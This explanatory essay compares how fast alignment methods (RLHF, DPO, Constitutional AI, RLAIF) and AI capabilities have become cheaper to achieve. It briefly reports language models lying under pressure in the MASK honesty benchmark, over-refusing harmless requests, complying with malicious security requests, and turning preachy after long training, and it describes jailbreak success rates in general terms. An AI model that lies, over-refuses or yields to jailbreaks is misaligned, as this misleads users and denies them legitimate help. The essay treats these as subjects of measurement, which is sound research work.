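# Has the efficiency of alignment techniques improved as fast as the efficiency of AI capabilities?

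## What would it mean for alignment to become more efficient?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, which includes keeping them harmless, honest and hard to misuse. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, much of this effort goes into further training after the model has learned from text. That training uses human judgements, example answers, computing time and researchers' time. Alignment becomes more efficient when it takes less of these resources to produce the same good behavior.

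Several research groups have estimated how fast the cost of a given level of ability falls, but nobody seems to have published comparable estimates for alignment. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) looked for papers that directly measure the effort needed to bring models of different sizes to a fixed safety target, and found none. The closest studies mostly compare two to five model sizes and define "safe" differently, so any comparison of the two rates has to start with definitions.

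### From base model to assistant

A language model begins as a base model, which its developer trains on an enormous body of text only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The base model can continue a web page fluently, but it may respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called this objective misaligned because predicting web text is a different task from doing what a user asks, safely. Their remedy was a three-step method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turned OpenAI's base model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT.

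1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** People write good answers to sample prompts, and the base model trains on them until it imitates the style. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the project, and this step used some 13,000 prompts.
2. **Reward modeling.** The fine-tuned model produces several answers to one prompt and a person ranks them. Each recorded judgement that one of two answers is better is a preference label. A second network, the reward model, learns from these labels to give every answer a numerical score.
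3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model answers a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the model towards answers that score well. No human labels enter here.

In the second step, the reward model's scores for two answers, r_A and r_B, give a predicted probability of 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) that a person prefers answer A to answer B. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88%. Because the reward model only approximates what people like, the third step also includes a penalty for drifting far from the fine-tuned model. Without it, training could produce answers that score highly but that no person would choose.

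Two later families of methods change parts of this recipe. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on preference labels without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. In constitutional methods, a model judges or rewrites answers using written principles, which replaces many human labels. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes these methods as a response to the limits of human feedback.

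Developers also no longer go through the steps just once. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production teams keep updating the preference data, the safety policies and the reward models. This makes the cost of aligning one model harder to interpret, because it may include work that the lab did for earlier models.

### Measuring efficiency

Efficiency is the input that a fixed result requires, turned upside down: half the input means twice the efficiency. Suppose an input falls from R0 to R1 over t years. Then

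annual factor = (R0/R1)^(1/t)

halving time = ln 2 / ln(annual factor)

Suppose a lab needs 40,000 preference labels to reach a certain harmlessness score, and four years later it needs 4,000 to reach the same score. That is a tenfold reduction, and the fourth root of 10 is 1.78, so the number of labels needed falls by a factor of about 1.8 each year and halves about every 1.2 years (ln 2 / ln 1.78). An annual factor of 1 would mean no progress, and a factor below 1 would mean that reaching the same score took more labels than before.

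Machine learning researchers adopted this measure largely through *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). At the time, researchers mostly reported higher scores without reporting how much computation they had used to get them. Hernandez and Brown, both at OpenAI, compared the computation that different networks needed to reach the same score. They chose the score of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off modern interest in neural networks. To match it, a model had to include the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of test images from the ImageNet collection. They then took newer networks, mostly from public code, and measured how much computation each one used before it reached that score.

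AlexNet took 90 passes through the training images, while EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, took 4, or about 22 times fewer, and used about half as many operations per image. Together, these savings cut compute 44-fold over seven years. Hernandez and Brown put the halving time at 16 months, which the formula above converts to an annual factor of about 1.7. Over the same period, Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, made a given amount of computation about 11 times cheaper.

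The study's estimated rate is now mainly of historical interest, but any attempt to measure alignment efficiency the same way would share its weaknesses. One weakness is that the result depends on the choice of endpoint. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if training had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. This difference barely changes the annual factor over seven years (1.6 instead of 1.7), but over a single year it would inflate the factor by nearly half, which matters because comparisons between alignment methods often span only a year or two.

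The choice of target can matter much more. Hernandez and Brown tried a higher accuracy level on the same images and got almost the same halving time, 17 months, but for translation they found a 61-fold fall in compute in three years. Anson Ho's *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* cites a later analysis of image classifiers in which the halving time changed by a factor of ten depending on the accuracy level chosen, and Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* raises the same problem with the AlexNet figure. Ho also distinguishes how much less compute today's methods need to match an old result from how much more compute the old methods would need to match today's results. The two can differ, and the annual factor measures the first.

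The measure also works only after somebody has reached the target. No system before AlexNet had matched its performance, so there was no earlier compute figure to compare it with, and the factor of 44 leaves out any efficiency gains that made that first success possible. Hernandez and Brown thought such breakthroughs were probably the larger part of progress. This could be a serious gap for alignment. If no method in 2022 could produce a certain level of resistance to misuse with any amount of resources, then R0 does not exist, and we cannot calculate an annual factor for the first method that succeeds.

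### Three things to hold fixed

The fixed result for ability is a test score, but it is less obvious what to fix for alignment. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proposed that an aligned assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and most later work builds on those three criteria. Helpfulness overlaps heavily with ability, while honesty and harmlessness are closer to what people mean by safety. Resistance to deliberate misuse needs a separate score.

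**Harmlessness** means not giving help or content that causes harm. Ouyang and colleagues first asked their contractors to mark answers as "potentially harmful", but this took too much guessing about how someone would use the text. They switched to narrower yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer denigrates a protected group or contains violent content. Labs now mostly send a model harmful requests and count the share of acceptable responses. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score, so labs also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model turns down. Anthropic reported both rates for Claude Opus 5. Improving one rate can worsen the other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, reports that in tests as a software agent, the new model helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model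 in the comparison, but also refused malicious requests least often.

**Honesty** means not stating what the model has reason to think is false, and signalling what it does not know. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) saw no way to measure it, because that would require comparing a model's output with its beliefs, which nobody could observe. They measured truthfulness instead, for example by checking how often a model added facts that were not in the text it was summarizing. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) asks a model the same factual question several times in neutral terms and treats a consistent answer as its belief. It then puts the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as writing a press release for a company with something to hide. A statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, and the honesty score is one minus the share of lies.

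This separates honesty from knowledge. A model that holds a wrong belief and repeats it under pressure is inaccurate but honest. The distinction matters because, across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose strongly with training compute while honesty, if anything, fell. On a truthfulness test, the bigger models' greater knowledge would have looked like progress in alignment. The honesty score doesn't count evasive answers as lies, however, so a model that dodged every awkward question would look perfectly honest. The score also leaves out the second half of the definition, for which Askell and colleagues suggested calibration, meaning that a model should be right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence.

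**Refusal robustness** is how well a model's refusals of dangerous requests hold up against jailbreaking, or attempts to get around them. It is usually measured by the attack success rate: testers disguise or rework each request on a list of dangerous requests, using known attack methods, and count how often the model gives a usable answer. Success rises with the attacker's effort, such as the number of rephrasings tried, so "5% attack success" means little unless the tester also reports which attacks were used and how much effort went into them. A defense could look twice as efficient only because the tester stopped sooner.

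Canale combines these conditions by defining "alignment burden" as the amount of a stated resource that a stated method needs to bring a model from a stated starting point to a safety target. The target must limit violations, over-refusal and how much ability the model loses in the process. Alignment efficiency is the inverse of this burden. Canale is interested in how the burden grows as models get larger, whereas an annual factor compares it at two dates. Stating the starting point matters for both. A 2026 method applied to a 2026 base model may need fewer labels than a 2022 method applied to a 2022 base model because the method is better, or because the newer base model already had most of the behavior.

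### Data, compute and human labor

"Cheaper" can refer to three different inputs, and they need not move together.

Data is the number of demonstrations, preference labels or other training examples. Even this is hard to count consistently. InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. The dataset's 33,000 prompts therefore correspond to anything from about 200,000 to 1.2 million preference labels, so counting pairs instead of prompts could make the same dataset seem thirty times larger.

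Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, including those used to generate and score answers. Published compute figures are easier to compare, but they leave out a good deal. Türkoğlu (2026) notes in *Large Language Models* that the compute reported for InstructGPT doesn't include the cost of the human labels.

The third input is human labor, where Ziems and colleagues distinguish data workers, who label examples and rank answers, from the developers who design the training. Data workers' hours grow with the number of labels, and a lab may have to pay for them again for its next model. Developers' hours go into finding a method, which other teams can then reuse with little more work than reading about it.

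An alignment technique can use less of one input and more of another. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 preference pairs that were included in the DPO stage of the open model OLMo 3. A large model wrote the preferred answer in each pair and a much smaller model wrote the rejected one, on the assumption that the larger model's answer would be better, so nobody had to compare the two. There were several times as many of these pairs as InstructGPT's 33,000 ranked prompts, but they took almost no human labelling time.

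Research labor can also substitute for data. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI systems acting as researchers invented about 1,600 training methods against nine kinds of misbehavior. For seven of the nine, the methods that trained on more examples scored no better or barely better than the rest. The methods also differed in many other ways, so extra data could still help any one of them. But the result suggests that searching for a good method brings gains that a larger dataset does not. Hernandez and Brown left that search out of their figure, which covers only the final training run and not the failed experiments before it. An annual factor for labels or compute also omits this effort.

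Dollar cost is a poor measure of whether training methods have improved, because it also reflects other savings. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to reach one image-recognition target fell tenfold, while entrants in a public contest cut the dollar cost of reaching it 184-fold. The extra savings came from better chips, cheaper cloud services and fuller use of the hardware.

### Better behavior or cheaper behavior

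Most published results in alignment report that a new model or method produces better behavior than an old one. For example, InstructGPT made up facts in 21% of its answers on tasks such as summarization, compared with 41% for GPT-3. We can't infer a gain in efficiency from this improvement, because GPT-3 had received no alignment training whose cost we could compare with InstructGPT's. Similarly, if this year's model refuses more harmful requests than last year's, the developer may have found a better method or may simply have paid for more labels.

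Suppose the invented lab from earlier used 40,000 labels to reach a harmless response rate of 90%. Four years later, a new method reaches 90% with 4,000 labels, a tenfold gain in efficiency. If the lab still uses 40,000 labels with the new method, it might reach 96%, and users would notice the change in level. But the lab might also have reached 96% by using 200,000 labels with the old method. Users would see the same improvement, even though alignment had not become more efficient.

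If each method's score is plotted against the number of labels it uses, the vertical distance between two curves shows the difference in level, and the horizontal distance shows the difference in efficiency. Researchers usually report the vertical distance. Askell and colleagues, for example, gave their preference models extra training on public rankings such as Stack Exchange votes, then compared them with ordinary preference models after 500 and 5,000 labelled pairs. The extra training raised accuracy at both points, and they rightly called this better sample efficiency. But calculating how many times more efficient it made the models requires knowing how many pairs the ordinary models would have needed to reach the same accuracy, and that requires the whole curve, or at least a few more points on it.

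The number of labels needed for a given improvement depends on the shape of the curve. Where the curve is steep, a gain of ten points may take only twice as many labels, while near the top, where it flattens out, a single point may take ten times as many.

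## How fast has capabilities efficiency improved?

For capabilities, researchers have enough results to fit curves, and several groups have used them to estimate the factor by which efficiency improves each year. Their estimates range from about 1.1 to 60. Much of the disagreement is about what to measure, because the groups fixed different targets and counted different inputs.

### Compute for a fixed level of prediction

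Most later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Their fixed target was a level of loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model's loss is higher when it gives less probability to the token that comes next. Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an older collection.

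Hernandez and Brown had measured how much compute each image classifier used before it matched AlexNet. Ho and colleagues instead fitted an equation to results that were mostly already in print. It relates loss (L) to the number of parameters, or adjustable values, in the model (N) and the number of tokens it trains on (D):

L = A/N^α + B/D^β

The constants A, B, α and β are fitted to the data. Loss falls as the model or its training text grows, with diminishing returns. Ho and colleagues then added time by treating the value of each parameter and each token as growing at a compound annual rate. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so adding the two growth rates gives the growth rate of compute efficiency.

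In their preferred version of the equation, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 per year (1.8 to 6.3). This estimate covers only pretraining, not the steps that turn a base model into an assistant, and its data end in 2023.

People often quote a much larger number from the same study, a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, which comes from extending the halving time over nine years. Ho and colleagues never observed even a 10,000-fold gain between two models, because nobody in 2014 was training language models with anything like the compute needed to match those of 2023. This is the same problem as the missing R0, and they warned that the extrapolation would mislead if some innovations only help in large models.

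### Gains that appear only in large models

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, then removed one innovation at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including the transformer itself, gave a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token after another. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the savings from different innovations partly overlap.

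Some changes were too hard to test this way, so the figures for those are other people's estimates. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, might contribute a factor of 2, and better training data perhaps a factor of 3. Even with these included, the total gain was less than a factor of 100.

They explain the shortfall by arguing that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes and found that the transformers' loss fell faster as compute increased. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the two curves to a 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations gives a factor of 352.

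A smaller gain of the same kind came from correcting how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training text. Early advice put too much into model size, and the resulting inefficiency grew with compute budgets. Correcting this improved efficiency 3.7-fold at 2023 scale, and improvements that work equally well at any scale added about 2.6-fold. Combined with the larger gain, these multiply to about 3,360-fold over eleven years, or 2.1-fold per year.

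Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare them by their logarithms. The move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the total (ln 352 / ln 3,360), and adding the correction to model size brings the share that depends on scale to 88%. For a model trained with only 10^16 operations, the gain over the whole period was perhaps 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year. At the pace of Moore's law, the gain would have been 32-fold in ten years.

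The factor of 352 is somewhat doubtful because it depends on extrapolating across several orders of magnitude of compute from experiments whose largest transformer had 29 million parameters. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning might narrow the gap. Still, when they made the difference in slope 25% larger or smaller, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the progress. Ho and colleagues, working from historical results, estimated that the transformer gave only about a sevenfold gain. The two studies roughly agree on the annual pace of progress, but their estimates for the transformer, its most important cause, differ by a factor of about fifty.

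Scale dependence also makes the rate of improvement depend on the baseline. Suppose a lab adopts a mixture-of-experts transformer and then changes only the size of its training runs. Its algorithms seem to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind at every increase in scale. But their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at twofold, so they show no improvement against that baseline.

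Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this matters less inside AI companies. They probably compare new methods with their own recent ones every few months, at roughly the scale they are using, so growing compute has little time to inflate the result. Alignment papers usually make short-range comparisons too, applying an old method and a new one to the same base model. Rates measured from a 2012 baseline are therefore a poor match for these comparisons.

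### Compute for a fixed test score

Loss is only a proxy for ability, but ability tests go out of date quickly. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while recent models get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an older reasoning test, so neither test is useful for comparing models released many years apart.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) got round this by putting models and tests on one scale. It assumed that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve with the difference between its ability and the test's difficulty, reaching 50% when the two are equal. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, a computer can search for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. GPT-4's estimated ability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was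 2.65, in units that mean little by themselves.

They then related ability (C) to training compute (F):

C = k log F + b

Here k is the ability a model gains from extra compute when its training recipe stays the same, and b is the quality of the recipe. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same C with less compute. Setting the old and new versions of the equation equal to each other gives

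annual factor = F_old/F_new = e^(Δb/k)

Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but share a training recipe. Three families were suitable, all from Meta (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, which implies that efficiency improved by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

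So the estimate depends heavily on twelve models from one company. A low k means that extra compute adds little ability, so better recipes must account for more of the progress. With k from Llama 2 (0.20) the annual factor is 4, and with k from Llama 3.1 (0.12) it is 20. Including statistical error, the range is 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it. When they tracked the models with the best recipes instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9.

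The equation assumes that k is the same at every scale. The LSTM experiments call this assumption into question, and Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test it. Still, their estimate has a big advantage over those based on loss, because test scores reflect post-training as well as pretraining. This difference and the later period may partly explain why their estimate of 6 is higher than the loss-based estimate of 2.7.

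### How fast others catch up

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. The analysis combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with ability scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each level of ability, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. Depending on the details of the analysis, the compute needed to reach a given level falls 16- to 60-fold a year, halving every two to three months.

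The main objection came from a commenter on the LessWrong version of the post, who argued that the result depends largely on Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many people think the developers of both models made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute. The commenter expected that excluding the two models would lower the rate to something like earlier estimates.

Suppose a lab uses 10 units of compute to reach a level of ability that the best methods of the day could have reached with 2. A year later, another lab reaches the same level with 1. The catch-up rate is tenfold, while the best available methods have improved only twofold. The catch-up rate may matter more to someone worried about how soon dangerous abilities will take little compute to reach, but it is a poor measure of how fast methods improve.

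Training compute has also become a less complete measure of the resources needed to reach a given score. Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering, can reach a score with less training but use more compute for each answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. A model may also reach a score by learning from a stronger model's answers, in which case its own training compute leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model. Ho and colleagues removed models trained this way from their Rosetta Stone estimate for this reason.

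### What the labs have disclosed

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, so outside estimates involve a lot of guesswork. In late 2026, two companies released some of their own figures. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. That loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did in 2022–2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026).

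In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the same kind of data for the company. Kaplan also explained that pretraining loss describes only the base model, so it misses anything that reinforcement learning adds afterwards. Developers now rely on reinforcement learning to teach models to write code and solve scientific problems.

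oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of ability. It also lists a loss of about 0.904 for both OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1, though GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149).

This affects the comparison with alignment because models also learn to be helpful, honest and harmless through reinforcement learning. An annual factor based on loss leaves out much of the recent progress in capabilities and the stage of training where most alignment work happens.

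Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, although compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used under 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates had typically been too high. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post. A reply there points out that the largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish added that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

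Ho and colleagues found the opposite balance for 2014 to 2023, with compute budgets growing about a million-fold and algorithms contributing less. Kaplan's statement is about a later period, so both could be right. A ceiling of 10^26 operations doesn't give an annual factor, but it casts doubt on rates that depend on outsiders' guesses about compute. If those guesses were too high by the same proportion every year, the annual factor stays the same. If they were too high by the largest proportion for the newest models, progress has been faster than the published estimates suggest.

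### The price of running a model

All of these estimates concern the cost of making a model, not the cost of using one, which can fall for reasons unrelated to better methods.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run three tests on different models between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price available at the time, then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell. Counting tokens matters because a reasoning model may have a lower price per token and still cost more per answer. They focused on models that were the best value at release.

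The price fell 5.3-fold a year for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7-fold a year for a set of competition mathematics problems. Gundlach and colleagues summarize this as 5 to 10 times a year. Their estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, was 4.7-fold a year, but it is based on 13 data points and has a 90% confidence interval of 0.7 to 32, so the price may not have fallen at all.

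To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at open-weight models. Anyone can download and host these, so competition among hosts should keep their prices close to the cost of the hardware. Prices for these models fell about 4.6-fold a year on the science and mathematics questions. The price of hardware with the same performance fell about 1.4-fold a year. Dividing 4.6 by 1.4 leaves a roughly 3-fold yearly improvement from algorithms.

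The figure of 3 holds for the best-value models. With every open-weight model included, the price of a given score on the science questions fell about 1.2-fold a year. Cheaper chips alone would have cut prices by more than that, so the algorithmic factor drops to 0.85, though the interval of 0.4 to 1.7 includes modest progress. Before the adjustment for hardware, prices also fell much faster for the highest band of scores on the science questions (31-fold a year) than for the lowest (1.7-fold).

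In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published in September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost fell about 13-fold a year across five benchmarks. Because this figure measures cost, it should be compared with the 5- to 10-fold estimate rather than the 3-fold estimate for algorithmic progress.

Even as the price of a given level of performance fell, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the newest models were larger and reasoned at greater length. Developers can also lower running costs by training a small model for much longer than usual, so that it can match a larger one. Some of the fall in price therefore reflects costs that moved from running models to training them.

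### Is better data an algorithm?

In these studies, "algorithmic progress" means whatever improvement remains after accounting for the quantity of compute and, in the price study, for hardware as well. That remainder includes gains from better training text. The equation in Ho and colleagues' 2024 study counts tokens but does not measure their quality, so a cleaner dataset would look like a better method. The study estimated that about 17% of the improvement from a 2012 network to GPT-3 came from getting more out of each token and only 2% from getting more out of each parameter. The equation cannot show how much of that 17% came from better methods and how much from better text.

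There is little direct evidence on data. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on it. They cite one comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other in efficiency, while the creators of a newer dataset claimed a tenfold gain. Their accounting leaves a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000 unexplained, and they offer data selection as one possible explanation. They also cite Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), whose title makes a stronger claim.

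Comparing the two fields fairly means counting better data as an efficiency gain in alignment if we count it in capabilities. Suppose a lab matches its old harmlessness score with a tenth of the preference labels by hiring experts and discarding careless judgements. By the convention in the capabilities studies, that is a tenfold efficiency gain. If we counted only better training algorithms in alignment, its progress would look slower because we had applied a stricter rule.

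Efficiency estimates for capabilities and alignment also usually leave out the money and compute used to produce better data. Filtering text takes compute, experts charge more than casual workers, and a dataset written by a strong model depends on that model's training. The hypothetical lab might pay ten times as much per label and save no money overall. A fair comparison would include the money and compute spent on data for both capabilities and alignment, or for neither.

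If cleaner pretraining text also produces base models that need less correction, it would improve the efficiency of both capabilities and alignment, so their rates of improvement would not be independent.

### Choosing a rate for comparison

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combined several estimates into one for an economic model of whether AI could speed up its own development. Half the weight went to the algorithmic part of the fall in prices. The other half was split equally among Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate, an estimate for image recognition, and the part of Gundlach and colleagues' total that doesn't depend on scale, which is an annual factor of only about 1.1. The weighted average is an annual factor of 2.5, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. This may suit Tadepalli's model, which needs a single number, but it mixes training efficiency with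 running costs and language with images, so it is better to keep the estimates separate when comparing them with alignment.

| Source | Fixed target | Input | Period | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss on standard texts | Pretraining compute | 2012–2023 | 2.7 (1.8–6.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025), large scale | Loss | Pretraining compute | 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
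| Gundlach and colleagues (2025), small scale | Loss | Pretraining compute | 2012–2023 | about 1.3 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined score on many tests | Training compute | up to 2025 | 6 (1–50) |
| MIRI | Ability score, catching up | Training compute | 2023–2025 | 16–60 |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2026), all best-value models | Scores in science and mathematics | Price of running the test | 2024–2025 | 5–10 |
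| Gundlach and colleagues (2026), open-weight models | Scores in science and mathematics | Price, with hardware savings removed | 2024–2025 | about 3 |
| Epoch AI (September 2026) | Scores on five benchmarks | Cost of reaching the score | up to 2026 | 13 |

The Rosetta Stone estimate of 6 is the best match for an alignment figure that counts training compute, because both would hold a test score fixed and include post-training, and the periods overlap. But its range of 1 to 50 is so wide that alignment factors of 2 and 20 would both fall well inside it, so neither could show that alignment is behind or ahead. The three rates based on loss have narrower ranges or look more precise, but they describe a stage of training that comes before most alignment work.

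MIRI's figure can fairly be compared with an alignment result only if that result is also about catching up, such as a small lab copying the behavior of an expensive assistant. The price estimates suit safety measures that cost money every time someone uses the model, such as a filter that checks each request. The 5 to 10 or the 13 is the right kind of number for the filter's cost in dollars, while the 3 is closer for the computation it uses.

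No row measures preference labels or hours of human work, the inputs that alignment papers most often report. The closest equivalent is the number of practice rounds a learning system needs to reach a fixed score in games and simulated robot tasks. Ho and colleagues (2024) cite work by Dorner showing that efficiency by this measure doubled every 5 to 18 months, an annual factor of 1.6 to 5.3. But a simulator produces practice rounds automatically, while each preference label in the original RLHF recipe took a person's time.

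## How far has feedback from AI replaced human labels?

Since 2022, developers have handed much of the labelling to language models, most of all in training for harmlessness. Anthropic used about 44,000 human comparisons of harmful answers in an April 2022 study and none in a December 2022 study. But people still supplied the labels for helpfulness and did a lot of other work that isn't counted as labelling.

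### The human baseline

InstructGPT, trained on roughly 13,000 demonstrations and 33,000 ranked prompts, is a poor baseline for harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training, even when a user asked for something harmful, and asked their contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final tests. The contractors also wrote about 90% of the demonstration prompts, because few customers were sending plain instructions to GPT-3 at the time.

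An Anthropic study from the following month is more useful. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two answers at every turn. For helpfulness, they asked for help with a task and picked the better answer. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful answers (red teaming) and picked the more harmful one.

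Over three rounds, this produced 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness (44,000, 52,000 and 22,000) and 44,000 for harmlessness. Nearly all the harmlessness comparisons came from the first round. A conversation typically gave about four comparisons, so the harmlessness set took roughly 11,000 conversations. Around 20 people supplied about 80% of the data.

These labels were noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of the pairs they checked, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The accuracy of the preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model) rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling of the dataset improved accuracy by about the same amount but required twice as many new labels as the previous doubling.

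### Constitutional AI, step by step

In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues tried to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmlessness. They used a list of written principles instead, which they called a constitution. The method has five steps.

1. **Critique.** The process starts with an assistant that Anthropic had trained with RLHF for helpfulness alone, so it tends to go along with harmful requests. It answers one, such as a request for help getting into a neighbor's wifi. A fixed instruction, drawn at random from 16 principles, then asks it to point out what is harmful about its own answer.
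2. **Revision.** The assistant rewrites the answer to remove the harm. It goes through critique and revision four times for each request, with a newly drawn principle each time.
3. **Fine-tuning.** A base model trains on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so that it stays useful.
4. **AI comparison.** The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful request. A second model reads both, along with one of another 16 principles, and chooses the less harmful one. The probabilities that it gives to the two options become the label, so a close call counts as a close call.
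5. **Reinforcement learning.** A preference model trains on the AI labels for harmlessness and on human labels for helpfulness. The rest works as in ordinary RLHF.

People wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 harmful requests, and a model wrote the other 140,335 after seeing examples. Each request produced one AI comparison, and the preference model also trained on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people still made about 43% of the comparisons. If Anthropic had also used its 44,000 human harmlessness labels, the total would have been about 179,000 human labels, so dropping them reduced the number of human labels by about a quarter.

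Constitutional AI used about four times as many harmlessness labels as before, so it was no more efficient in terms of the number of training examples. It saved human labor by using more data and computation.

To test the result, crowdworkers chatted with two models at once and chose between their answers. They judged the constitutional models more harmless than the RLHF models at a given level of helpfulness. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the testers, unlike the workers who had labelled the RLHF model's training data, were told to prefer an answer that explained its objections over a canned refusal when both were equally harmless. The earlier workers had often rewarded evasive answers, so fresh human labels collected under the new instructions might have closed part of the gap.

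Still, the need for fresh labels is a real drawback of the human method. Constitutional models that trained for too long became preachy and started telling users that they were "valued and cared for". The researchers could respond by rewriting some principles and generating the labels again, without having crowdworkers redo thousands of comparisons.

### Swapping only the labels

Constitutional AI changed the requests, the answers and the labels at once. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google changed only the labels. They kept the conversations and pairs of answers from Anthropic's published comparisons, but had a large model, PaLM 2 L, choose between the answers again. They then trained one small model with the human choices and another with the AI choices.

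In a study by Lee and colleagues, human raters judged 88% of answers from a model trained on AI labels to be harmless, compared with 76% for one trained on human labels and 64% for the starting model. Raters liked the two trained models equally for summarizing and for helpful conversation. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones at 2023 prices.

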